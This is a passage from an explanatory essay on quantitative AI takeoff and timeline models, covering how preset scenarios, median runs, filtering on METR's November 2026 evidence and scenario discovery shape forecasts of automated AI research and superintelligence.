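In the Anthropic Institute's model, $d$ and $a$ probably tend to rise together, because firms have more reason to use AI if it saves them more time. Other links could work the opposite way, for example if rapid layoffs make workers resist AI and slow its adoption. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their settings, so nobody can calculate how unlikely their extreme scenario is, but it clearly depends on several assumptions at once. Starting from the substantial scenario, moving any one of the three pace settings to its extreme value multiplies the rise in productivity by 1.5 to 1.8, while moving all three multiplies it by 4.4.

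Davidson's work shows the same effect with only two parameters. In a simplified calculation, he combined an aggressive gap of one order of magnitude with an aggressive speed of two orders of magnitude a year, and got a takeoff of half a year. With a conservative gap of eight orders of magnitude and a conservative speed of half an order of magnitude a year, he got 16 years. Both results fall outside the middle 80 percent of takeoffs in his Monte Carlo simulation, which ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

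A family of scenarios that runs from mild to severe can also miss the worst case. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's pace of AI with the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and finding work, and added a weak supply of capital. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. This combination suits a story about workers who lose badly to fairly mediocre AI better than any of the three presets.

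### The pull of the middle scenario

People who see three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. Korinek and colleagues say that their scenarios aren't predictions, and they avoid the word "central", but a reader new to the subject will probably still remember the middle scenario's growth rate of 5.4 percent.

Setting every parameter to its most likely value may not produce the most likely result. Davidson's best-guess run is easy to narrate because it is one coherent future, but its takeoff was slower than most of those in his Monte Carlo simulation.

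A wide spread between scenarios can also give the false impression that they cover every possibility. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios all omit financial crises, catastrophes, political conflict and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work. GDP is between 1.6 and 32.4 percent higher in them than in a world without AI, but this isn't evidence that AI can't cause a slump, because the equations rule one out even when 12 percent of workers are unemployed.

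### Why presets are still useful

Presets are still useful because two people who disagree about AI can load the same one, change one value each and see how much of their disagreement those changes explain. They can't do this with two novels, or with two growth forecasts from different models. The comparison is also easy to make. Open Philanthropy advised even non-technical readers of Davidson's report to try the model themselves, and the Anthropic Institute has a website where readers can do something similar with its scenarios.

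Presets also commit their makers to numbers that people can check. The Anthropic Institute's paper assumes that $m$ and $d$ follow S-shaped curves, so anyone can calculate their values for the years before 2030. In mid-2026, AI performed about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. By mid-2027, that share should be about 1.9 percent in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one.

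Telling these scenarios apart will be difficult at first, because the starting point is a rough estimate. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent as the initial value of $d$. An error of a few points in that value would be as large as the first year's difference between the modest and substantial scenarios. By 2030, the three shares are 4, 12 and 30 percent, and even a crude survey should be enough to distinguish them.

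## December 2025: the AI Futures Model and software-driven takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates software research at one leading AI company. Its main subject is a takeoff in which AI research speeds up enormously while most of the economy carries on as before. Neither GATE nor the Anthropic Institute's model can produce this kind of takeoff.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. AI systems enlarge the AI research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. Researchers call the result a software intelligence explosion if the loop can keep accelerating progress without extra chips or people.

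### Why the model leaves out the economy

A company can change its software much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, so if takeoff lasts only a year or so, the company will have roughly the chips it would have had anyway. The AI Futures Model therefore treats the company's computing power and human staff as exogenous.

In GATE, faster research takes more money from world output. Potlogea and Ho take a software intelligence explosion to mean that algorithms become several orders of magnitude more efficient within a year. From GATE's default starting pace, even a hundredfold gain would require research to go about 8.9 times as fast. With $\lambda$ at 0.14, research spending would have to rise by a factor of

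$$8.9^{1/0.14} \approx 6 \text{ million}$$

This does not yet account for ideas getting harder to find. No economy could supply that much money without first growing at the absurd rates that Potlogea and Ho mention.

The AI Futures Model avoids this problem because AI labour enters research directly, but it leaves out wages, unemployment and GDP. It also assumes that the company's success never brings in extra money for chips. The model's milestones for general ability are rough conversions from ability at AI research.

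### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate when that will arrive, the December version starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of programming task that AI can complete with a given reliability. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person.

Suppose that AI can complete one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, that this horizon doubles every four months, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that horizon takes 11 doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives in three years and eight months.

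The model then adjusts this straight-line trend. Slower growth in computing power or hiring would delay the date, while AI's help with research would bring it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which implies an infinite horizon, and that steady doubling would never reach one.

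The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the doublings start to speed up. When Daniel Kokotajlo switched to steady doubling and kept his other parameters, his date moved five years later, to 2034.

### Where experiment compute becomes the limit

In the AI Futures Model, coding and experiment compute are complements, so faster coding helps less when a company has no more chips for its experiments. The model also assumes that coders working in parallel get in one another's way, so a hundred times as many coders together work only about ten times as fast.

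This table uses the model's median value for how easily coding and compute can substitute for each other. For simplicity, it gives them equal weight and holds compute fixed.

| Coders compared with today | Speed of coding | Rate of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 10,000 times as many | 100 times | 6.7 times |
| 1 million times as many | 1,000 times | 13 times |
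| Unlimited | Unlimited | 87 times |

If a company had a million times as many coders, most of them would be waiting for chips. The modellers are highly uncertain about how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, and their 90 percent range runs from 2 to about 200 times.

### Automating research taste

A company that can't run many more experiments can still choose better ones. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste. It covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, progress depends on

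$$\text{research effort} = \text{taste} \times \text{rate of experiments}$$

In December, the model's median assumption was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical colleague. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all the coding and matches the top human's research taste.

How long this takes depends on how much automated coding has already sped up research, how good AI's research taste is at that point, and how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows. The project based its estimate of that rate of improvement on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This was a weak basis for one of the most influential numbers in the model, because skill at choosing experiments may improve much faster or slower than skill at a game, for example.

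### When each doubling is faster than the last

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model's final milestone is superintelligence, defined as an AI that exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

To see whether taste alone could drive an explosion, imagine that coding and compute stop improving. AI R&D uplift then doubles whenever taste doubles. Each doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before, where

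$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. At the median values, $m$ is 0.248 and $\beta$ is 0.315, so taste doubles about once for every four doublings of efficiency. After those four doublings, the software is 16 times as efficient, and progress at the same pace requires 2.4 times as much research effort. Better taste only doubles the effective research effort, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.2 times as long as the first did.

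The table compares this ratio with 0.7, roughly the value in the group's April 2025 model. The first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

| Doubling | Length if $b = 0.7$ | Total time | Length if $b = 1.2$ | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.4 months | 20 months | 14 months | 26 months |
| 5th | 2.9 months | 33 months | 25 months | 7 years |
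| 10th | 2 weeks | 39 months | 5 years | 26 years |
| 20th | 10 hours | 40 months | 32 years | 187 years |

With a ratio of 0.7, the total time never exceeds

$$\frac{12}{1 - 0.7} = 40 \text{ months}$$

however many doublings there are. With a ratio of 1.2, the total grows without limit. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times as fast, take a little over three years in one case and 26 years in the other.

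Doublings that last only hours are hard to believe. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points to generation time, the time each pass through the loop takes. If developers need at least a month to build each new system, at most 12 generations fit into a year, and ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Ord also shows that progress can be faster than exponential without reaching such a limit. In one of his equations, successive doublings could take 12, 7, 5 and 4 months. The ratio between successive doubling times rises towards one, so the total time keeps growing. The first four doublings take 28 months on this path and about 30 on the path with a constant ratio of 0.7, so nobody could tell the two paths apart from the first few years.

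### The results of December 2025

At median parameters, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, so research taste alone did not produce an accelerating loop. But in 38 percent of simulations each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17 percent it took less than 0.7 times as long.

A ratio above one doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because in the full model the company keeps getting more chips and its automated coders keep improving. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, 26 percent of runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three years. In other runs the acceleration did not last, and AI reached superintelligence only after much more compute became available.

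Early dates tended to go with fast takeoffs, partly because the modellers had linked the parameters for coding and taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. If takeoff starts later, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make it extremely fast.

Both forecasters adjusted the model's output before presenting it as their own view. Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for training data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. A similar adjustment to the April 2025 model had turned out well. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile to 2085.

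Lifland adjusted his takeoff forecast the other way, raising his estimate of the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent. The model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. A company with vast amounts of AI labour might also switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. He felt the Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and he thought arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than better parameter estimates.

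### Theories of the software loop

Other researchers have since derived conditions for an explosion with different equations. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed and finds that an explosion requires two things to improve quickly enough. AI must become able to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. It must also do more work per chip, or the company will spread the same computing power ever more thinly over the tasks AI can do.

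Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research, which must be above one. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for work per chip. Because the second is so close to one, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations. The share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, the main limit in the AI Futures Model, so 49 percent may be too high.

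Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent. At the August 2026 pace of 15 points a year, a 9 percent gain per point would make researchers about 3.6 times as productive after a year, while the threshold would require about eight times. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but find that it is getting stronger.

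These conditions apply to software on its own. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration. It gives about 65 percent for a loop through better chip designs and 80 percent for one through making more chips, both of which would presumably take longer to start.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make one another more productive, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, even if each is too weak to do so alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work in other fields produces a singularity, meaning infinite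 output in the equations, within six years. This supports Lifland's view that the AI Futures Model makes some takeoffs too slow by leaving out the economy.

### Why the date moved by three to five years

The April 2025 model, which the group published with *AI 2027*, predicted the date of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. At median parameters, that date was January 2027 if time horizons doubled at an increasing rate and September 2028 if they doubled at a steady rate. The December model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

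| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row mostly reflects corrected mistakes. The old model had in effect assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated how much the AI systems of the next few years would help. The project attributed only 0.6 of the five years to METR's measurements coming in below its earlier prediction, so a forecast date can change mostly because modellers revised their model, rather than because of new evidence about AI.

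Several newspapers made the change look larger or more definite than it was. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they compared 2027, previously the group's single most likely year, with the date the new model gives when its parameters are set to their medians. Kokotajlo's own median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

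### A simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, tests how much of that complexity is necessary. Kwa objected in particular to the parameter that makes later doublings of the time horizon easier, because changing it alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

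Kwa's version has eight parameters and no time horizons, and doesn't separate coding from taste. If AI can do a share $f$ of research tasks almost instantly, human labour becomes more productive by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, the same formula as the low end of the range in Davidson's model. At 99 percent automation, the factor is 100. AI never automates every task, so the factor stays finite. The median run still reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, and by 2035 most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research.

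Kwa concluded that the larger model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. This agreement is more reassuring about the equations than about the inputs, because Kwa took many parameter values from earlier models or from asking around, and copied the approximate path of computing power after 2030 from the AI Futures Model.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

AI progress in early 2026 was faster than the group had expected. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that Kokotajlo's had shifted similarly. After METR revised its tests and evaluated new models, the forecasters thought that time horizons doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

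Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The new version of the model can instead use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1.

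Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from METR's lowest figure for current uplift, 1.04, and autumn 2027 if it starts from the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey. The wide disagreement about current uplift therefore shifts the date by only about two and a half years. The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggested about 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

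The group's other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship, assuming somewhat slower growth, to the revenue they expect when the Automated Coder arrives.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for each method and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

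The final forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combined the methods with each person's adjustments.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by | 50 percent by | 90 percent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

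Halstead thought the model's forecasts were too confident, partly because companies might not be able to trust AI's work even when the AI had the technical skill to do it. That would slow the growth of uplift.

The August version also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because a better algorithm no longer improves the company's AI immediately. The company has to train a new model first, which adds something like Ord's generation time to the simulation. But Lifland also assumed that AI's research taste would improve faster, based on early results from P-Zero Research, which was testing it directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

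By November, after keeping only the model runs that fit new evidence from Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

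## 2025–2026: choosing which simulated run to narrate

A Monte Carlo simulation of a takeoff model may produce 10,000 futures, but a story can follow only one. A writer can avoid the choice by using a preset, which fixes every parameter in advance. A writer who starts from the whole set of runs needs a rule for picking one, and the obvious rules lead to different runs.

### What counts as a typical run

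Suppose takeoff has two stages. AI takes over programming in the first and the rest of AI research in the second. Each stage independently has a 40 percent chance of lasting one year, 25 percent of lasting two and 35 percent of lasting six.

| Rule | Length of takeoff | Share of runs with that length |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest length for each stage | 2 years | 16% |
| Median length for each stage | 4 years | 6% |
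| Median total length | 7 years | 28% |
| Most common total length | 7 years | 28% |

Setting each stage to its median length gives the median-parameter run. Modellers like this run because it is an actual run of the model and is easy to explain. The AI Futures Project used it to compare its old and new models "for ease of reasoning". But a single slow stage is enough to make the whole takeoff long, so 58 percent of runs in the example take longer than the median-parameter run.

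Runs that share the median date can unfold differently. In one seven-year takeoff, AI replaces programmers within a year and takes another six years to automate the rest of the research. In another, replacing programmers takes six years and automating the rest takes one more. A writer who picks a run for its date still has to choose among these, perhaps by taking the one closest to the middle on everything else.

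The most common outcome depends on how the modeller groups the results. In the example, seven years is the most common single length, but if the runs are grouped into three-year spans starting at two years, the largest group is two to four years, with 42 percent of runs. The average is no better, because it is six years and no run lasts six years.

A writer can also choose a run for its stakes. If a very fast takeoff has a 10 percent chance and would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country, while a slow one has a 50 percent chance and would do five units, the fast one accounts for four times as much expected damage. That is a good reason to write about it, as long as the writer tells readers about the 10 percent probability. *AI 2027* makes a related comparison with the American military, which simulates a war over Taiwan because preparing for one is useful.

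### Medians from different runs

Writers often read the median of each variable off a chart instead of choosing a single run. These three invented runs show how that can go wrong. Each number is a growth factor between 2027 and 2031.

| Run | Physical computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage, research breakthroughs | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Ordinary building, stalled research | 10 | 3 | 30 |
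| Building boom, steady research | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Median of each column | 10 | 10 | 180 |

Effective compute is the product of the other two columns, so growth factors of 10 and 10 should give 100, but the bottom row has 180. The model's equations don't allow that combination, so no simulated run contains it.

Averaging the runs year by year can also mislead. If economic growth jumps from 3 to 30 percent in 2028 in one run, in 2030 in another and in 2033 in a third, the average rises from 3 to 12, then 21, then 30 percent. A writer who follows the average will describe a society with years to adjust, though growth jumps all at once in every run.

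### AI 2027 and its most likely year

*AI 2027* was set in the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median estimates were later because AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past, which gives the distribution a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 47 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 74 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

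Many readers thought the authors expected superhuman AI by the year in the title. The same confusion led some newspapers to exaggerate how far the group's forecasts had moved. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario to prevent such misunderstandings.

Even close readers mixed up the terms. In the online exchange *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one reader complained that the story was faster than its authors' mode, or most likely case. One of the authors replied that it was faster than their median, and that most of their modes had been around 2027 or 2028. Another reader had understood "mode" to mean a story built by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, but the author had meant only the most likely year.

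The second reader also pointed out that a story built this way will tend to be too fast. In the two-stage example, choosing the most likely length for each stage gives a takeoff of two years, while the most common total is seven. An author who always picks the most likely next step can therefore write a story that is faster than their most likely outcome, even if they judge every step correctly.

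### Early dates go with fast takeoffs

The date a writer chooses for the arrival of a superhuman coder constrains the rest of the run, because that date is correlated with how aggressive the takeoff is. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, 17 percent of all runs had a takeoff loop at least as aggressive as the one in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 35 percent of runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

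A writer who sets superhuman coding in 2027 and then copies the model's median takeoff combines parts of different simulated futures. But 65 percent of the runs with early dates had a less aggressive feedback loop, so an early date doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The safest procedure is to discard the runs with other dates and choose from the rest.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The modellers also linked the parameters for coding and research taste, so the 35 percent partly reflects what they already believed.

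Kokotajlo doubted the link between how long takeoff lasts and when it happens. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the direction of that link depends on which parameter changes. Lowering the training requirement makes takeoff shorter and earlier, while narrowing the FLOP gap makes it shorter and later. A writer should find out which parameters cause a correlation before building a plot on it.

Correlation also complicates stretching an old story's timeline, the easiest way to update it. In February 2026, when progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project calculated that the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if that pace continued. The calculation slows every event by the same factor, but a run of the model with a later date might have a different kind of takeoff.

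### The evidence of November 2026

The AI Futures Project chose its runs based on evidence in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and surveys of employees. The team also interviewed about 15 people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

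METR based its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled partly on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues used this share to arrive at their 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Applying the 80 percent on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same number:

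$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

This is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from better algorithms and from larger training runs, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is

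$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Without extra chips, researchers must work four to nine times as fast for research to go two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the required speedup to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times.

Almost nobody had expected such a large speedup. The AI Futures Project had published its latest forecasts less than three months earlier, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had reviewed GATE, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

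The group did not change the model's equations or parameter ranges, but kept only the runs in which AI's speedup in November matched the new estimate. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would have reached that estimate. Among the runs that matched, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

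Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. It excluded many runs that matched the November figure but had accelerated too steeply to get there, so the median moved later. In a simplified calculation, a run that goes from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November increases the part above 1 from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling it every 3.3 months. A run that was only at 1.1 in May must double that part every 2.1 months to reach 1.7. If both continue at these rates, the slower run needs 11 months for a further tenfold rise in the part above 1, and the faster one needs seven.

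The filtered model gave an earlier date than any of the simpler methods the group tried.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
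| Extrapolation of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The group's overall forecast was less precise than the filtered median: the milestone would probably arrive sometime in 2027. Its members also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. A writer who opens a story in February 2027 is using one output of the model, not the group's forecast.

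### What filtering can repair

Filtering corrects bad guesses about parameters. If the modellers gave too little weight to runs in which AI helps research a lot, new data can shift weight to those runs without anyone deciding which parameter was wrong. Each surviving run is complete, so the filter also changes every other variable consistently. In the median filtered run, for example, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. Anyone with access to Anthropic's models could test this, and if it were false, the run would have produced the right speedup for the wrong reason.

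A filter is only as good as the measurement behind it. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Keeping only the matching runs treats the chosen figure as certain. Suppose that 96 percent of runs have a speedup near 1.3 and 4 percent have one near 1.7, and that METR's result would be five times as likely in the second group. The right weight for the faster runs is then

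$$\frac{0.04 \times 5}{0.04 \times 5 + 0.96} \approx 17\%$$

A strict filter gives them 100 percent. The actual evidence, much of it redacted, may well be stronger than in this example.

Filtering also can't add a cause that the model omits or correct one that it misestimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation but didn't rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Greenblatt calculates that experiment compute at twice its usual level would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no further help from AI. Dividing this out of a twofold acceleration leaves a factor of 1.6 for everything else, while the lower estimate of 1.4 leaves only 1.1. If extra chips caused part of the acceleration, a filter set at 1.7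 keeps runs in which AI is too capable, and their dates are too early.

Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer firing 98 percent of them to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 by the same reasoning. Surveys at two companies aren't conclusive, but the gap is large enough to make the self-reports hard to trust.

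A big surprise should also lower confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that the equations are right, then sees a result that had a 4 percent chance of happening if they are right and a 30 percent chance if they are wrong. The forecaster should now be about 55 percent sure. Filtering the existing runs skips this step because it assumes that one of them is correct. Lifland and his co-authors looked for mistakes in both the parameters and the structure but reached no strong conclusions.

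The problem gets worse later in each run. METR's evidence concerns AI research at one company, but the filter also changes these later years because the model links research progress to general ability. Tadepalli notes that sceptics of early superintelligence dispute this link. They expect AI to need data from other fields that it can't get by doing AI research, and METR's findings don't test that.

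In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the findings strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. They count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra chips, but they don't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. A filtered run therefore gives a writer a reasonable guide to the next few months at an AI company and a much weaker one to the years after that.

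### Choosing several runs

Planners in other fields often choose several runs instead of arguing over the best one. RAND analysts developed a method for this, called scenario discovery, in the 2000s for problems such as water planning in California. The analyst runs a model thousands of times and marks the runs that produce an outcome that matters. An algorithm then searches for a few simple conditions that hold in most of the marked runs and few of the others. One common algorithm starts with the full range of every parameter and repeatedly trims off a thin slice that contains few marked runs, until only a small "box" of parameter values remains.

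Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all marked runs that fall inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that are marked. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 170 are marked for having a very aggressive takeoff loop, the same proportion as in the AI Futures Model. If a box with two conditions, AI's research taste improving quickly and ideas getting harder to find only slowly, contains 150 runs, 120 of them aggressive, its coverage is 71 percent and its density is 80 percent. A writer can narrate a run from the middle of the box, and the plot has to establish those two conditions. The 50 aggressive runs outside the box arose under other conditions, which might be worth a second story.

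Climate scientists face a similar choice on a larger scale. For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected more than 3,000 pathways from modelling teams, checked them, and sorted those with enough data by the warming they led to. It then picked five to illustrate different strategies, such as relying heavily on renewable energy, reducing demand, or removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Each of the five is a single run of one model, so its energy use, land use and emissions are consistent with one another. The panel warned against treating the number of pathways in a category as its probability, because teams submit whatever runs they happen to have.

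AI modellers seem to have barely used either method, though some of their results come close. Sytsma describes the rare runs in which Tool World outgrew Agent World as having inefficient agents and too little computing power. Scenario discovery produces descriptions of this kind, and this one could be the premise of a story about an AI boom that disappoints. Filtering the AI Futures Model for superhuman coding in 2027 also selects a set of runs, but the published results are statistics about the set, not a narrative of one run.

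A modeller could easily copy the climate panel's approach by grouping runs by the date of the Automated Coder and the length of takeoff, then choosing the actual run nearest the middle of each group. Unlike the climate panel, the modeller could also report each group's share of the runs as a probability, because the runs are drawn from stated distributions. Those probabilities would only be as good as the modeller's guesses about the parameters.

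The set should include at least one early run and one late one. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when 2027 passes without the crucial events.

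## 2025–2026: adding regulation, pauses and public backlash to the models

GATE, the AI Futures Model and the Anthropic Institute's model have no equation for parliaments, voters or protesters, so sampling more runs will never produce a parliamentary ban on large training runs. The user adds politics as an exogenous shock by choosing a measure and a date, changing the number that the measure would affect, and running the model again.

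### Which number to change

*GATE*'s intended uses include studying policies such as caps on training runs, taxes on hardware, and subsidies or taxes on research. The AI Futures Model takes a company's computing power as an input, so a user can enter slower growth.

| Political event | What the user changes | What the writer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A law against very large training runs | Cap on training in GATE | Who enforces it, and who cheats |
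| A tax on AI chips | Hardware price in GATE | Who gets the revenue |
| Cuts in support for AI research | R&D wedge in GATE | Where the researchers go |
| Local opposition to datacentres | Adjustment costs in GATE | Whether builders move elsewhere |
| Export controls, or a treaty on chips | Compute growth in the AI Futures Model | What rivals do |
| Rules that reserve some jobs for people | Nothing yet, as GATE leaves this to a later release | Which jobs |

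Adjustment costs are the extra costs of building in a hurry. From the equation in Epoch AI's documentation, the price of the last chip added in a year, compared with the normal price, works out as

$$(1 + a\,x)^{\chi - 1}$$

where $x$ is the number of chips added as a share of those already installed, $a$ is roughly the time it takes to expand production, in years, and $\chi$ sets how steeply the price climbs. Values of 2 for $a$ and 4 for $\chi$ reproduce the model's default prices. A world that adds as many chips in a year as it already has then pays 27 times the normal price for the last one. Suppose that protests and planning disputes raise $\chi$ to 5. Buyers willing to pay the same top price now add only 64 percent of the existing stock. A 50 percent tax on chips, with $\chi$ left at 4, would reduce the addition only to 81 percent, because the price climbs so steeply that buyers can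 offset the tax by slowing down slightly.

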